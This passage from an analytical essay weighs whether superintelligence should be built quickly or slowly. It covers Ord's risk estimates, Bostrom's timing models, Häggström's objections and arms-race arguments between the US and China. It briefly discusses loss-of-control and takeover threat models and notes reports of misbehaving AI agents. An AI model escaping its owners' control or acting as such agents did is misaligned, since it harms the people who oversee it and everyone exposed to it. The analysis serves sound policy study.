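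The argument also depends on forecasts of the other dangers, which can be badly wrong. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 1999 message by Yudkowsky. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and wanted some kind of superhuman intelligence very soon to prevent it. Anyone who acted on this forecast would have taken large risks with AI to prevent a war that did not happen. Yudkowsky has since reversed his position, and in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI.

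### State risk and step risk

A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 because it has an extra year to happen. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the first creation of superintelligence. Waiting before the transition doesn't add to a step risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

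If superintelligence arrived sooner, humanity would spend less time exposed to state risks, such as nuclear war, which add up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to them. Other dangers combine a state risk with a step risk, which comes from making a particular transition. Learning to engineer a pandemic is a step risk, but once many people can do it, the world stays vulnerable until its defences catch up.

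In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged that the state risks were low compared with the step risk from AI. He therefore thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad for humanity's long-term prospects, since it would bring AI sooner. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the idea of a Great Filter. Astronomers can detect roughly 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilization that has spread among them, so something must stop nearly all civilizations from getting that far. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, it probably isn't a runaway superintelligence, because a superintelligence that spread through space would be visible too. Some danger that usually comes before superintelligence may therefore be much larger than it looks.

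If the sky looks empty because something other than AI usually destroys civilizations before they spread, that would be a reason to hurry. But we may have already passed the main obstacle, for example if life almost never begins. A superintelligence could also destroy its makers without spreading into space. The empty sky is a reason to be less sure that the other risks are small, but it gives little evidence of which ones are large.

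### What Ord's estimates imply

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020). They are personal judgements, because there are no past human extinctions to base them on. The last column shows each risk spread evenly over the century.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe this century | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
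| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.033 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 0.033 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |
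| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Depends on when it arrives |

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) used these figures to ask whether it would be better for superintelligence to arrive sooner or later. The first five rows are state risks, which add up to about 0.003 percentage points a year, or about 3 points over a thousand years. For AI, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to solve alignment. Each year of delay would then reduce the risk from AI by about 1 point, some 300 times the state risk it would add.

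If Ord is roughly right, the existential risk from nuclear war and climate change is almost no reason to hurry to build strong AI. But this calculation leaves out catastrophes from which humanity could recover, and someone who cares mainly about preventing those has a stronger reason to want help from AI soon.

The step risks from other technologies matter much more. Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and the remaining risks from human activity together have about an 8% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, if they are independent. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, which presumably come mostly from new technologies, make up more than three-quarters of this. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year. Delaying superintelligence therefore reduces the total risk if each year of delay lowers the risk from AI by more than about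 0.08 points. McAleese's guess is that each year lowers it by 1 point, which is about twelve times as much.

In a 2024 lecture, Ord described how the risks had changed since his original estimates, but he gave no new odds. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst scenarios for emissions and warming looked less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For pandemics and AI, he described changes in both directions, such as better vaccine technology and AI that could help people misuse biology. The changes for climate and nuclear war hardly affect the sum. Even if the nuclear risk were ten times Ord's original figure, all the state risks together would come to only about 0.012 points a year.

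### When would hurrying be safer?

The break-even point is a little lower than 0.08, because superintelligence can protect humanity from other dangers only if it doesn't cause a disaster itself. Let r be the risk from launching superintelligence now, d the amount by which a year of waiting would reduce r, and h the risk from everything else during that year. Humanity survives with probability 1 − r if developers launch now, and with probability (1 − h) × (1 − r + d) if they wait a year. Waiting is better when d is greater than about h × (1 − r).

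The table gives this break-even point under several assumptions, all in percentage points a year. It includes the small state risks.

| Assumption | Other risk in a year of waiting | Break-even if AI risk is 10% | Break-even if AI risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures, spread evenly over the century | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.044 |
| The same, but superintelligence would remove only half the other risk | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
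| The whole 8% falls in the next ten years | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| AI makes engineered pandemics ten times as likely during the wait | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

A reduction of 1 point a year is above the break-even rate in every row. But if alignment would take 500 years to solve instead of 50, a year of delay would reduce the risk by only 0.1 points, and hurrying would be safer in the last two rows. Nobody has a good way to measure how much a year of delay would reduce the risk. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research removes nearly two-thirds of the danger, which would be more than 30 points if the risk started at 50%. Someone who wants to hurry in order to reduce existential risk has to believe that AI is already nearly safe, that extra time would achieve very little, or that the other dangers are much larger or closer than Ord thought.

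There is a case for the last belief. Ord's figures are for the century as he expected it to go, and he may have expected superintelligence to arrive partway through and deal with some of the other dangers. If so, the risk in a world that kept waiting could be higher than 8%. A biologist who thinks that thousands of people will soon be able to make a dangerous virus will find the third row more realistic than the first.

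However, AI is helping to bring that danger closer, so how much biological risk a year of delay adds could depend on when it comes. A pause before developers release models that can substantially help attackers adds little, while a later pause leaves the world exposed throughout, as in the last row. If AI creates most of the danger, developers can't escape it by building AI sooner.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine the discoveries of the past hundred years arriving in ten. They would include penicillin and the structure of DNA, but also the atomic bomb and modern biological weapons. Rapid AI progress could similarly bring a century of other step risks within the same few years as the arrival of superintelligence. The original argument rests on the assumption that superintelligence could come before the other dangerous technologies, but it may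 instead lead to them at about the same time.

### Bostrom's case for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a different argument for speed. He considers only the interests of people already alive, and sets aside what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether AI systems have moral status. For people alive today, the biggest threat is death from ordinary causes, which kill about 170,000 people a day. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease.

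His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

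In reality, developers can also wait. Bostrom therefore adds a second model, in which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people continue to die at the usual rate. These are some of the delays that maximise life expectancy, as given in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
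|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Delays are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves very fast, people don't have to wait long, and if it hardly improves, they gain little by waiting.

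Some of the results change a lot with small adjustments to what people value. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch now. If people care 3% less about each successive year in the future, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch now. Adding a modest dislike of gambling with one's life makes the best delay 4.4 years. Bostrom warned readers of the online version not to fixate on the specific numbers, and we can't conclude much from them in a case like this. The delays vary less when safety improves quickly.

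Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off. This usually favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait long and have less to lose. A healthy 20-year-old has more reason to wait for safer AI.

### Longer lives or less existential risk?

Bostrom's models provide little evidence about whether AI would protect humanity from pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, because their results depend mostly on deaths from ageing and ordinary disease. An average person with 40 years left has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. By contrast, Ord's estimates imply about a 1 in 1,100 chance each year of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI.

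We can put the second number into the same kind of model and choose the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival, rather than the one that gives present people the longest lives. The table starts from an AI risk of 50% and assumes that Ord's yearly rate continues throughout the wait.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Longest lives for present people | Lowest existential risk |
|---|---|---|
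| 1% | Launch now, at 50% risk | Wait about 180 years, until the risk is 8% |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years, until the risk is 19% | Wait about 39 years, until the risk is 0.8% |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years, until the risk is 3.4% | Wait about 9 years, until the risk is 0.1% |

The table is not a good reason to plan a 180-year wait, since safety research won't improve at a constant rate for that long and no government could enforce such a delay. The right-hand column also gives no weight to the billions of people who would die of old age during the wait. But the gap between the columns is large, so someone could accept every step of Bostrom's reasoning about present people and still think that a fast launch would greatly increase existential risk.

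Bostrom acknowledges that he has left out important considerations. He had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this for future work that, he wrote, "might never get done".

### Move fast, then pause

Bostrom suggests reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because safety research should speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. In his model, they make very rapid progress for the first weeks or months by testing the system and using it to help with their work. Progress is still fast for about another year, then slows as they run out of easy problems. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

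Suppose that a new system has a 20% risk of killing everyone, that a year of work would halve this to 10%, and that a second year would cut it only to 9%. Suppose also that 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. If developers launch immediately, a person alive today has an 80% chance of living to benefit. If they wait a year, the chance is 0.975 × 0.9, or about 88%. If they wait two years, it falls to about 87%, because deaths from other causes in the second year outweigh the gain in safety.

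In another version of the model, the decision-makers don't know at first how dangerous the system is, and they run safety tests. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. They do best if they launch fairly soon after repeated passes and keep working after failures. A developer can't respond to the results this way if its launch date is fixed or if it has already decided to launch whatever the tests find.

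The pause would be hardest in a race. A leader can stop for a year and keep its lead if its rivals are two years behind or have agreed to stop too. If they are two months behind, it may lose its lead before it finishes the most useful research. Bostrom thinks the length of the pause may be easier to choose than the date AGI arrives, since company leaders or governments could decide on it at the time. But developers who hurried because of competition may reach AGI with rivals close behind. They would then have taken the risks of moving fast without being able to take the pause that provides much of the safety.

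Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might start too early, so that people lose patience before the time when a pause would be most useful. Development might continue in secret, in less careful countries or in military programmes. If hardware kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. McAleese worries that cheaper hardware would also let more and smaller groups build superintelligence. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and some are also reasons to make agreements before AGI arrives.

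### Häggström's reply

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to leave out future people. He finds this surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that the long-term future matters enormously. Bostrom can say that he is only working out what follows from one point of view. But Häggström thinks researchers are also responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they leave for later, particularly when policymakers may act on it.

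Häggström also doubts that the models capture what people alive today want. Many care about their descendants, or about humanity continuing after them. He expects that an ordinary person would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does include some risk aversion, and argues that people's concern for the old and for the young roughly cancels out, but he counts only concern for people who already exist.

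Häggström points out that Bostrom's results include cases where developers should launch immediately despite a 95% risk. In the basic model, this happens only if further safety research would achieve nothing. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the best delay would be more than 15 years. The extreme case is therefore less relevant than it sounds, though lower risks that are acceptable under the model, such as 19%, would still horrify many people.

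Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Bostrom could answer that a dying patient hasn't consented to a delay either. But a laboratory that launches superintelligence isn't like a patient accepting a dangerous operation for themselves, because it makes the choice for eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of it.

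People who care only about themselves may also have reasons to wait. The notes in *Superintelligence 27* point out that anyone with a reasonable chance of a very long life by other means has much more to lose from a catastrophe. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would change the best timing. He thinks that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. So medical progress that doesn't need superintelligence would weaken his case for launching it soon.

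### What has to go right

For superintelligence to reduce the other risks, four things have to be true:

- It is aligned.
- Whoever controls it chooses to protect everyone.
- Other people and countries accept the protection.
- The protection arrives in time.

Competing goals weaken alignment most directly, because they tempt developers to cut corners on safety. McAleese notes that a developer must solve two problems to build an aligned superintelligence, but only one of them to build a dangerous one.

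An AI that does what its owner wants protects everyone only if its owner wants that. Bostrom warned in 2003 that the creators of a superintelligence might design it to serve only themselves or whoever paid for it, and Forethought also worries that people who control superintelligence could use it to seize power. An owner without such aims might still put its customers or citizens first, as rich countries did when they bought up much of the early supply of Covid-19 vaccines. Even a selfish government would want to stop outbreaks everywhere, because a virus that starts abroad can reach its own country. But it might prefer to keep its own nuclear weapons and disarm its rivals.

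Those rivals would then have good reason to refuse the protection. McAleese suggests that if new technology let almost anyone cause a catastrophe, preventing one might require worldwide surveillance or far better coordination between countries. A system that could watch every biology laboratory in China for signs of a weapon could also watch much else, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept it from Washington, or Washington from Beijing. Even before an offer, rivals might turn to the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect, because they could hardly be sure that the owner only wanted to protect them.

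Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race is itself a serious security risk for the United States if it rests on the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage. They prefer making the US AI industry more resilient, so that rivals would gain less by attacking it. A country that expected to survive coming second would also have less reason to fear the winner's help.

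Racing can improve only the chance that protection arrives in time, and even this benefit is uncertain. Bostrom expects that if AI dramatically changes death rates just before superintelligence arrives, it is more likely to raise them than to lower them. Systems slightly weaker than superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons or start a major war, while new medicines would still need trials. A race that brings superintelligence forward by five years may bring these dangers forward by the same amount.

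Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the four conditions has an 80% chance of holding if developers take their time, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or 41%. If racing makes the protection 95% likely to arrive in time but lowers the chance of each other condition to 70%, the combined chance falls to 33%. Even if racing guaranteed that the protection would arrive in time, the combined chance would be only 34%. The failures also differ in how much harm they do. If superintelligence arrives too late to prevent one pandemic, the survivors can still use it against the next, but a misaligned superintelligence may leave no survivors.

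## Should a careful developer race so that a careless one does not win?

No developer alone decides when superintelligence arrives, which makes it harder to weigh speed against safety. If a careful company waits, a careless one may get there first. Many people at the leading laboratories think this risk is a good enough reason to stay ahead.

### The argument for leading

The argument has five premises:

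1. Somebody will build strong AI soon, whatever any one developer does.
2. Developers differ in how careful they are and in what they would do with it.
3. The first to build it may gain a decisive advantage.
4. A careful developer can be first.
5. It would use its lead well, for example by slowing down when the work became dangerous.

The conclusion is that careful developers, and countries with good governments, should try to lead.

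Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this argument to countries in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological advantage of the American-led coalition that destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting in the 1991 Gulf War. He also feared that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, since robot soldiers and police would never join a revolt.

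Aschenbrenner thought a lead would make AI safer too. A country only two months ahead would have to rush through an intelligence explosion. With a lead of two years, it could use some of that time for safety, perhaps by stopping for six months at a critical moment or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits if China accepted rules on safety and proliferation. He considered an earlier treaty fanciful, because each side would gain too much by breaking it.

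Dario Amodei makes a similar argument about democracies. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He now wants to slow down, but Bauschard points out that Amodei's September 2026 essay limits the slowdown to the size of the lead American companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei repeats in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

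### How big is the American lead?

The best Chinese models are "several months or more" behind the best American ones, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The gap in computing power is much larger. Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. An earlier Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated that a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years.

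The lead in models is shorter partly because followers can learn from the leader. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports Anthropic's explanation that Chinese laboratories smuggle chips, rent American computing power abroad, and use thousands of fake accounts to copy what American models can do.

Theft could end the lead altogether. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the most important methods, or the finished model. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites a five-level scale of security on which AI companies reach level two or three. Only level five would keep out a determined and well-funded state, and no company can reach it in a few months. A country that races without fixing this may be producing research that its rival will steal.

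Parrack argues that the United States can slow its research without falling behind because its real advantage is in computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Doubling the number of chips doesn't double the speed of research, so this makes the American laboratory perhaps 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. It could therefore match its counterpart's pace with about 29% of its computing power (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

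Slowing down might also delay a developer less than it seems. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months in 2026, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks, and would give laboratories time to improve their security.

Parrack considers three objections:

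- **China might pool its computing power while American companies stay divided.** This wouldn't be enough by itself to close a ninefold gap. If three American companies each held a third of the country's total, each would still have three times as much as all of China.
- **Export controls might fail.** This is more serious. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander as saying that export controls could make the difference between a 30-fold advantage and a 1.7-fold one. A laboratory with only 1.7 times its rival's computing power would need 59% of it just to keep up.
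- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** It could misjudge how fast China was moving, or China could discover a much better method. Parrack suggests that America could spend, say, twice as much computing power on research as China does, which would leave some margin for error.

The AI Futures Project expects Chinese chipmaking to stay behind through 2027 and 2028, the years in which it expects an intelligence explosion. In *Why America Wins*, it also expects China to rely partly on smuggled chips, so the size of the lead depends a lot on how well America enforces its own rules.

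If Parrack is roughly right, the size of the American lead is a better argument for slowing down than for hurrying. But this argument applies to the country as a whole, not to a single company. Anthropic's closest rivals are other American companies, and it has no ninefold advantage over them.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives some of it up. There is some evidence that a leading company would. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also wants a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version.

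Others are less impressed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its own interests, but not always. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Shareholders who invested because of that forecast might not welcome a long pause.

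OpenAI's record is also discouraging. It promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it broke this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

The same question would arise if a government held the lead. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would care about a safety agreement, but that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

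Even a leading developer that wanted to use its lead well might not know how. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, who thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

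Amodei is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger because researchers now have suitable systems to study. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

People who favour racing also say that slowing AI would slow alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it.

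### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would for that reason be self-defeating. To benefit from winning, a country would have to get past three dangers.

The first is war, since rivals might attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this:

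- The rival doesn't understand what is at stake. But then it isn't racing, and there is no need to beat it.
- The leader keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely to work for a project that needs huge data centres and power supplies.
- The rival thinks it can still win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no spare time to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the research, it keeps up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Americans may see an overwhelming lead as a margin of safety, but Bauschard warns that China could see it as a sign that it is running out of time to act.

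The second danger is loss of control. A system that can defeat every army in the world can also defeat its owner's army. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals would have time to copy or stop gradual progress. A sudden leap also leaves developers the least time to work out how to control the system.

The last danger is a coup at home, which would be much easier because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. An American superintelligence built quickly and in secret could therefore end the democracy that supporters of the race want to protect from a Chinese one.

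Rendall and colleagues describe a slightly different set of three dangers: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. The danger of losing is easy to forget when people talk about the need to win. At most one country can come first, and a country that starts a race may lose it.

They also doubt the deal that Aschenbrenner hoped to offer China. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either frighten China into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable harm. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it keeps its lead in computing power.

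Aschenbrenner anticipated some of this. He expected the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous" and proposed the deal partly to weaken them. He could also reply that an authoritarian winner would face even fewer checks at home than an American one. This is a fair point about which winner would be worse, but it doesn't make the race less dangerous.

Superintelligence may also fail to give anyone a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need to be many generations ahead, for example with its AI at level 30 and its rival's at level 15. A rival only one or two levels behind could still defend itself. There would then be less reason to race, because winning would be less valuable and losing less frightening.

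### Does racing make the rival race?

A racer can accept all these dangers and still say it has no choice, because its rival will race anyway. Whether this is a good reply depends on what each country gains from racing and how its choice affects the other's.

The table shows the payoff to one country in four situations. The first three rows come from *Against racing to AGI* and the last from *The Manhattan Trap*. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order within each row matters much.

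| View | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After also doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows describe a classic arms race, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does. In the last row, a country should race only if its rival does. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is more than one in nine.

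Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not go this far. In their third row, racing gains nothing against a rival that holds back but helps against one that races, so it is never the worse choice. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival would hold back 60% of the time if this country did, but only 20% of the time if this country raced. Holding back is then worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4.

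There is good reason to expect that racing will make rivals race too. A country that sees its rival racing may conclude that restraint is hopeless, and China doesn't clearly seem to be racing towards superintelligence yet. Companies also influence one another. Amodei says his "race to the top" strategy means adopting good practices that other companies then copy, partly to compete for the same recruits. He says it doesn't mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the added influence isn't worth the acceleration, because Anthropic's precautions are still far from adequate and it could set an example from second place.

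*America First*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that slowing American laboratories would probably slow the development of open models elsewhere too. A laboratory that learns by copying the leader has less to copy if the leader slows down.

Supporters of racing doubt that China would slow down in return. Leavy (2026) makes the point in the title of an article, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders to notice AI's growing abilities and revenues whatever Washington said about a race, and then to make an enormous effort to catch up. He may be right that AI progress will alarm them more than talk of a race does. But racing speeds up that progress and adds to the talk, so it should alarm them sooner.

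Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, which is the hardest case for anyone who favours restraint.

### How bad would the rival's victory have to be?

Katzke and Futerman give a simple example of how racing can look rational. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. American leaders also see a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead if the United States holds back. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one.

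Not everyone would consider dictatorship and human extinction equally bad. When physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that a dictatorship nobody could overthrow would also be an existential catastrophe.

A slightly fuller example shows how much depends on this judgement. Here are some invented assumptions about a careful developer and a careless rival:

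- If both race, the careful developer has a 70% chance of winning. Its AI would then have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 30% for the rival's.
- If the careful developer slows down alone, its chance of winning falls to 40%, but its AI has only a 5% chance of causing a disaster.
- If both slow down, the careful developer again has a 70% chance of winning. The risk is 5% from its AI and 10% from the rival's.

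| | Disaster | Rival wins safely | Careful developer wins safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Only the careful developer slows down | 20% | 42% | 38% |
| The same, but its lead is so large that it still has a 70% chance of winning | 12.5% | 21% | 66.5% |
| Both slow down | 6.5% | 27% | 66.5% |

If the rival races regardless, slowing down lowers the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points but raises the chance that the rival wins safely by 21. Racing is then better if the rival's victory would be more than 3/21, or about 14%, as bad as a disaster. Many people would think a permanent dictatorship is at least that bad.

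The answer changes quickly if the rival might slow down in response:

| Chance that the rival slows down too | Racing is better if the rival's victory is at least this bad, compared with a disaster |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 63% or more | Not even if it is just as bad |

These figures leave out war. If racing also has a 5% chance of starting a war as bad as losing control of AI, the 14% in the first row becomes 31%.

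The case for racing is strongest when the rival is very reckless and unlikely to slow down if the careful developer does. Suppose the rival's AI had a 60% chance of causing a disaster when it raced, instead of 30%. If the careful developer slowed down alone, the total chance of disaster would rise from 32% to 38%, so it should race even if it doesn't care who wins.

The case for restraint is clearest when the careful developer has a large lead. In the third row of the outcomes table, it can slow down without reducing its chance of winning, so it gains nothing by racing, even if its rival never slows down.

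*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where two countries choose between pausing and racing, and racing has a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause. A country that is far ahead may pause even while its rival races, because it expects to win anyway. Two countries that are nearly level are the most likely to race, since cutting corners could decide who wins.

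By these standards, the United States has a fairly good case for slowing down if its advantage in computing power is as large as Parrack thinks and it can stop China from stealing its models. A single American laboratory is in a harder position, because competitors with similar resources could overtake it within months.

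## Can the benefits be had without the race?

There are two ways to get AI's protection without racing. People can build protective tools before superintelligence exists, or the competitors can slow down together. The two approaches complement each other, because factories and stockpiles take years to prepare and a slowdown would provide some of that time.

### Defences before dangers

In 2002 Nick Bostrom argued that governments and funders should speed up the technologies that protect people and slow down the ones that endanger them. He called this differential technological development. He thought it made little sense to be for or against technological progress in general.

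The reasoning depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose AI will let a small group make a dangerous new virus in four years' time. A good defence takes two years to design and four more to build, so people are exposed for two years. These are invented figures, but they show why speeding everything up may not help:

| What changes | Virus possible after | Defence ready after | Time exposed |
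|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| AI makes all design work twice as fast | 2 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| AI makes only the defenders' design work twice as fast | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| The virus becomes possible two years later | 6 years | 6 years | None |

Faster AI makes things worse in the second row because it does nothing for the construction work.

Many technologies are hard to classify as either protective or dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such a model could help a software company repair its products or help a criminal break into them. The developer can still favour defence by giving defenders access first.

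### Which tools should come first?

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought list the kinds of AI tools they want. Some would help people see what is coming, such as better forecasting systems, and some would help rivals reach agreements and verify them. Others would address particular dangers, such as software that screens DNA orders or automates alignment research.

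Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that general AI progress will eventually produce many of these tools. But they think people can speed up a chosen tool by collecting the training data it needs, building software around an existing model, reserving computing power for it or removing obstacles to its adoption. Getting a tool even a few months earlier could matter if it would otherwise arrive just after the danger. Public money would probably help most with tools that have few paying customers, such as those for treaty inspections, rather than forecasting tools, which traders will pay for.

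Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. His examples include clean indoor air, secure software and better ways to check information. Buterin wants defences, such as air filters, that people can use without handing power to a central authority, because he fears a world government with total surveillance almost as much as the dangers it would prevent.

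Some dangers may have no such defence. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) considers a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once somebody has invented it. Preventing its use could take extreme forms of surveillance and global cooperation, the sort of control Buterin wants to avoid. Buterin also doubted that defences would be ready in time if superintelligence was only a few years away, so in a 2025 follow-up essay he added a way to slow AI down in an emergency.

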